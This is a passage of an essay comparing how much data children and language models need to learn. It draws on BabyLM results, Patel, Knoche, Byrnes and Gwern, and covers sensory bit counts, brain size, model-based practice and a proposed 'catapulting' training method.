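The table compares scores from 2026 with random guessing. For 10 million words, it shows the range of scores across ten leading Strict-Small entries. For 100 million words, the English grammar score comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and was the best posted when that paper appeared. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the best score for world knowledge. Each of the other figures is the higher of two models' scores in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*.

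| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 50 | 67 to 73 | 80.8 |
| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world to judge what fits a context | 50 | – | 59.5 |
| COMPS | Infer that a new kind of thing shares its category's properties | 50 | – | 57.8 |
| Entity Tracking | Work out what a box contains after several moves | 20 | 17 to 29 | 22.3 |
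| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36 to 41 | 40.2 |

BabyLM models have clearly succeeded at learning grammar. In the 2025 round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they barely beat guessing on physical common sense.

Charpentier and colleagues also report that models did worse than people on a set of reading and reasoning tasks, even after fine-tuning. Other researchers found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. The models also can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. The organisers cite evidence that induction heads, the circuits that look up earlier matches, form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens.

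So a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but little else of what a child knows. A single ratio between human and machine efficiency doesn't show this difference.

### How many words does a person hear?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. He doesn't say how many hours he counts, but 16 hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, which gives a similar total of 210 million words.

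Lee and colleagues give a "generous upper estimate" of 1.4 billion tokens over ten years. That is about 400 tokens a minute for 16 hours a day, roughly an adult's reading speed. No child takes in that much language, so the figure is useful mainly as an upper bound.

| Human exposure | Ratio to 10 trillion training tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words in childhood (BabyLM) | 100,000 | 1 million |
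| 200 million tokens by adulthood (Patel) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 1.4 billion tokens in ten years (Lee and colleagues) | 7,000 | 70,000 |

The table treats a word as one token, which makes little difference here. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which fits only the largest training sets. But even with the most generous estimate of human exposure, the gap is still in the thousands, so better measurements of what children hear won't remove it.

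The choice of target is a bigger problem, because an 18-year-old and a frontier model have different abilities, and the model knows about far more subjects. Training loss doesn't offer a common target either. The essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do, although people do better at most things that matter. To compare data needs properly, one would have to pick an ability, such as following a story, and find how many words a child and a model each need to reach the same score.

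### Could evolution have done the pretraining?

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a baby may be more like a pretrained model than a randomly initialised one. Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of pretrained weights. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, since 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and loss functions, and that the brain still learns its equivalent of weights within a lifetime.

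This argument counts only the words in one lifetime and leaves out evolution's trial and error. It rules out a genome that stores a finished network, but not one that stores a short set of instructions that makes learning much faster. In the toy example of the rules and switches, setting 17 switches in advance took only 17 bits and cut the number of examples needed from 20 to 3.

In a June 2026 LessWrong post, Knoche thinks inherited drives such as curiosity probably explain part of the gap. Game-playing systems with a reward for novelty have learned games in which ordinary rewards are too rare to guide them. He also doubts that the brain has a much better learning rule than backpropagation, because the biologically plausible rules researchers have proposed generally do worse. A starting network or reward function that fitted in a few megabytes and cut the text needed for pretraining a thousandfold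 would show that evolution could explain the gap. The synthetic patterns tested so far have made training less than twice as fast.

Patel adds that evolution couldn't explain why a model needs so much data for each new skill even after pretraining, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. By data he means the examples and practice tasks that experts supply for further training. A model with a manual in its prompt can look much more efficient, as Gemini did with Kalamang. In a follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he accepts that models are becoming more efficient within a session, but argues that this efficiency disappears when the lessons have to be stored in the weights.

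### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

Patel's other example is driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel argues that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if we count the teenager's previous 16 years. Knoche objects to comparisons that count only the 20 or 30 hours of lessons. In his view, the teenager has been pretraining for nearly two decades, and the lessons are only the fine-tuning.

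He supports this with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues on how people use what they already know when playing a video game. Players had to finish a simple platform game with ladders to climb and hazards to avoid. The researchers then made versions without the usual clues. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting objects, disguised which surfaces a player could use, made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side.

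Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects together, the time needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising what worked. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller version of the game. Removing the meaning of the objects hardly affected the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders were for. It did worse when similar things no longer looked alike.

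If we count only time spent on the new game, and not earlier experience, prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster. But the experiment doesn't show that a person without prior knowledge would learn as slowly as the agent, because even in the hardest version, players still knew how to move around and knew that objects stay where they are. A fairer test would compare how many moves people and agents need to learn the same disguised game under the same rules.

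Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's entire dataset is unfair, but he thinks the brain would win a fair comparison too. No known algorithm can learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds. If one existed, he argues, self-driving car companies would already be using it, because it would be far easier than what they do now.

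Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but also thinks a suitable model would be too big for a car's computer. He gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system, perhaps with some other standard techniques, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as long as 30 hours, so a full answer to Byrnes would require success on the test he describes, which fixes the data for both the early experience and the lessons.

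Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million by themselves. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total comes to about 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old and Waymo's to about 70 times, so only Tesla's figure fits Patel's claim. However, neither figure measures how many miles the companies used for training, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

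### Counting what the eyes see

A child sees and touches things as well as hearing words, and Knoche argues that this experience closes most of the gap. His estimate counts bits:

$$1.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second} \times 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{waking seconds} = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

The first number is the output of the two retinas, allowing for their overlap, and the second is the time a child is awake before age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each has $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so the child receives about 15 times as much. Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the child's total.

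Patel's count is thousands of times smaller than Knoche's. He puts all the sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. His follow-up essay equates an hour of video with about a million tokens, and at that rate 105,000 waking hours come to 105 billion. Knoche's visual estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens at 4 bits per token. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but Knoche counts what leaves the eye, while Patel counts what a model would read after software had compressed the pictures.

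Gwern thinks the raw number of bits means very little, because most sensory input is repetitive. Someone who spends an hour looking at a computer in a quiet room receives billions of bits but could describe the hour in a few sentences. Knoche acknowledges that his figure still includes much of this redundancy.

Byrnes and Patel both use evidence from people with disabilities. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure. People who are deafblind or blind from birth are basically as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on a missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. His claim isn't obvious, since a child who grows up among fluent signers may see a great deal of language.

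Blindness is strong evidence that visual data isn't essential. How far this applies to sensory data in general depends on the disputed bit count. If vision supplies 99% of sensory data, as Byrnes says, a blind child gets less than a sixth as many bits as Knoche's text corpus contains. If the other senses together match vision, as Knoche's doubling implies, the child still gets about 15 times as many bits as the corpus. Touch could also teach much of what sight does, such as that objects are solid and fall when dropped. That objection is harder to sustain for deafblind people, who receive much less sensory data.

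BabyLM offers only a weak test of whether visual input reduces the number of words a model needs. Its organisers supplied 2.9 million captioned pictures for a separate track, but Gul and colleagues report that no entry beat the baselines. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and the format in which they were supplied may also have held the models back. A better experiment would use recordings from cameras worn by children. Researchers could train models on the same speech with and without the video, then measure how many fewer words the models need with video.

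### A hundred trillion synapses

Bigger models need less data, and the brain is bigger than any model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. These estimates make the brain 15 to 20 times as large if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, but nobody knows whether it is.

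Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula, which implies that even unlimited parameters would cut the number of text tokens a compute-optimal model needs to reach a given loss by a factor of only about 10. That would still leave about a 5,000-fold gap out of the original 50,000. The limit depends on the training recipe, but the experiments with heavy weight decay don't suggest that larger models would close the gap, since the fitted saving was barely greater for a model of unlimited size than for the largest model tested.

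Model size is a better explanation for self-driving cars. Knoche estimates that Tesla's onboard computer could hold at most about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A model that small relative to its data may gain much more from extra parameters than Patel's limit allows. Training driving models of many sizes on the same recordings, including models too large to run in a car, could test this.

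Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is an enormous language model, though he grants that the story "hangs together". The brain keeps learning throughout life, doesn't learn by imitation the way a language model does, and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

### Practising in the imagination

Knoche thinks language models also lack model-based reinforcement learning. GRPO scores attempts a model has actually made, whereas a model-based system first learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to plan or practise.

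EfficientZero V2, the system trained on two hours of Atari play, samples possible moves, predicts where each leads and searches the promising ones further. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. Large wins in fast games such as Asterix pull the average up. It beat the human baseline in 15 of 26 games, but in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 and the human baseline was about 70,000.

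Dreamer 4 learned to predict video of the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then trained inside its own predictions and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

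These results look impressive if we count only real experience. Patel notes that EfficientZero plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Byrnes, who wants to count imagined practice too, adds that a person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. A person's waking hours therefore limit the total of both, while a computer can run thousands of imagined games at once.

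Developers have had little reason to let language models practise in a learned model of the environment for mathematics and programming, where the real environment costs little to run. Such practice could matter more for work like negotiating or managing a business. To test whether it helps, researchers could give two agents the same small amount of real experience and the same computation, let only one practise in a learned model, and compare them on new cases. The hard part is building a good enough model of the world, which nobody has done for tasks as varied as those that language models handle.

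Knoche concludes that most ways of closing the data gap would use more computation per example, but Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train an AI with human-level abilities. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, so even a full explanation of the gap wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Gwern's puzzle

Gwern, by contrast, observes that neural networks often look about as efficient as people or animals in narrow comparisons. His examples include learning a language from one book, playing games with the human priors removed, and experiments that raised chicks in virtual reality and gave a network the same views. He compares AlphaZero's self-play games with all the games professionals have ever played, not with one player's games. If networks learn this well from small amounts of data, it is strange that pretraining needs trillions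 of tokens.

The language example doesn't count everything the model read before the book, while the chick experiment compares learners with similar visual experience. The two-loop view explains the language example, but not why pretraining itself is slow.

Gwern suspects that ordinary training settles too early on solutions that memorise. He takes the idea partly from grokking, in which a small network memorises a set of arithmetic problems, appears to stop learning, and much later begins to solve new ones. He proposes training a model of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, repeatedly raising the learning rate to push the model out of its current solution and lowering it again to let it settle. He calls this catapulting. He expects such a model to remember little of its text and to score badly until late in training, but then to generalise far better than current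 models.

The proposal dates from April 2024, and nobody has tested it at close to this size. The closest evidence is mixed. In the data-limited experiments, bigger models did better with heavy weight decay, but they improved smoothly rather than suddenly. Mandal and colleagues used a similar learning-rate cycle, but only to build an ensemble. Gwern could reply that all these models were thousands of times too small.

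The computation for a first test is within reach. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 trillion parameters on ten passes through 100 million words would take about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, only slightly more than training Chinchilla took in 2022. Holding the weights in memory would be much harder, and Gwern expects training to need many small steps that can't run in parallel. He suggests starting with a few trillion parameters and testing the model on arithmetic and on images designed to fool it. If a model like that beat the best BabyLM entries on grammar, world knowledge and object tracking, it would be strong evidence that the need for trillions of tokens comes from how developers train models.
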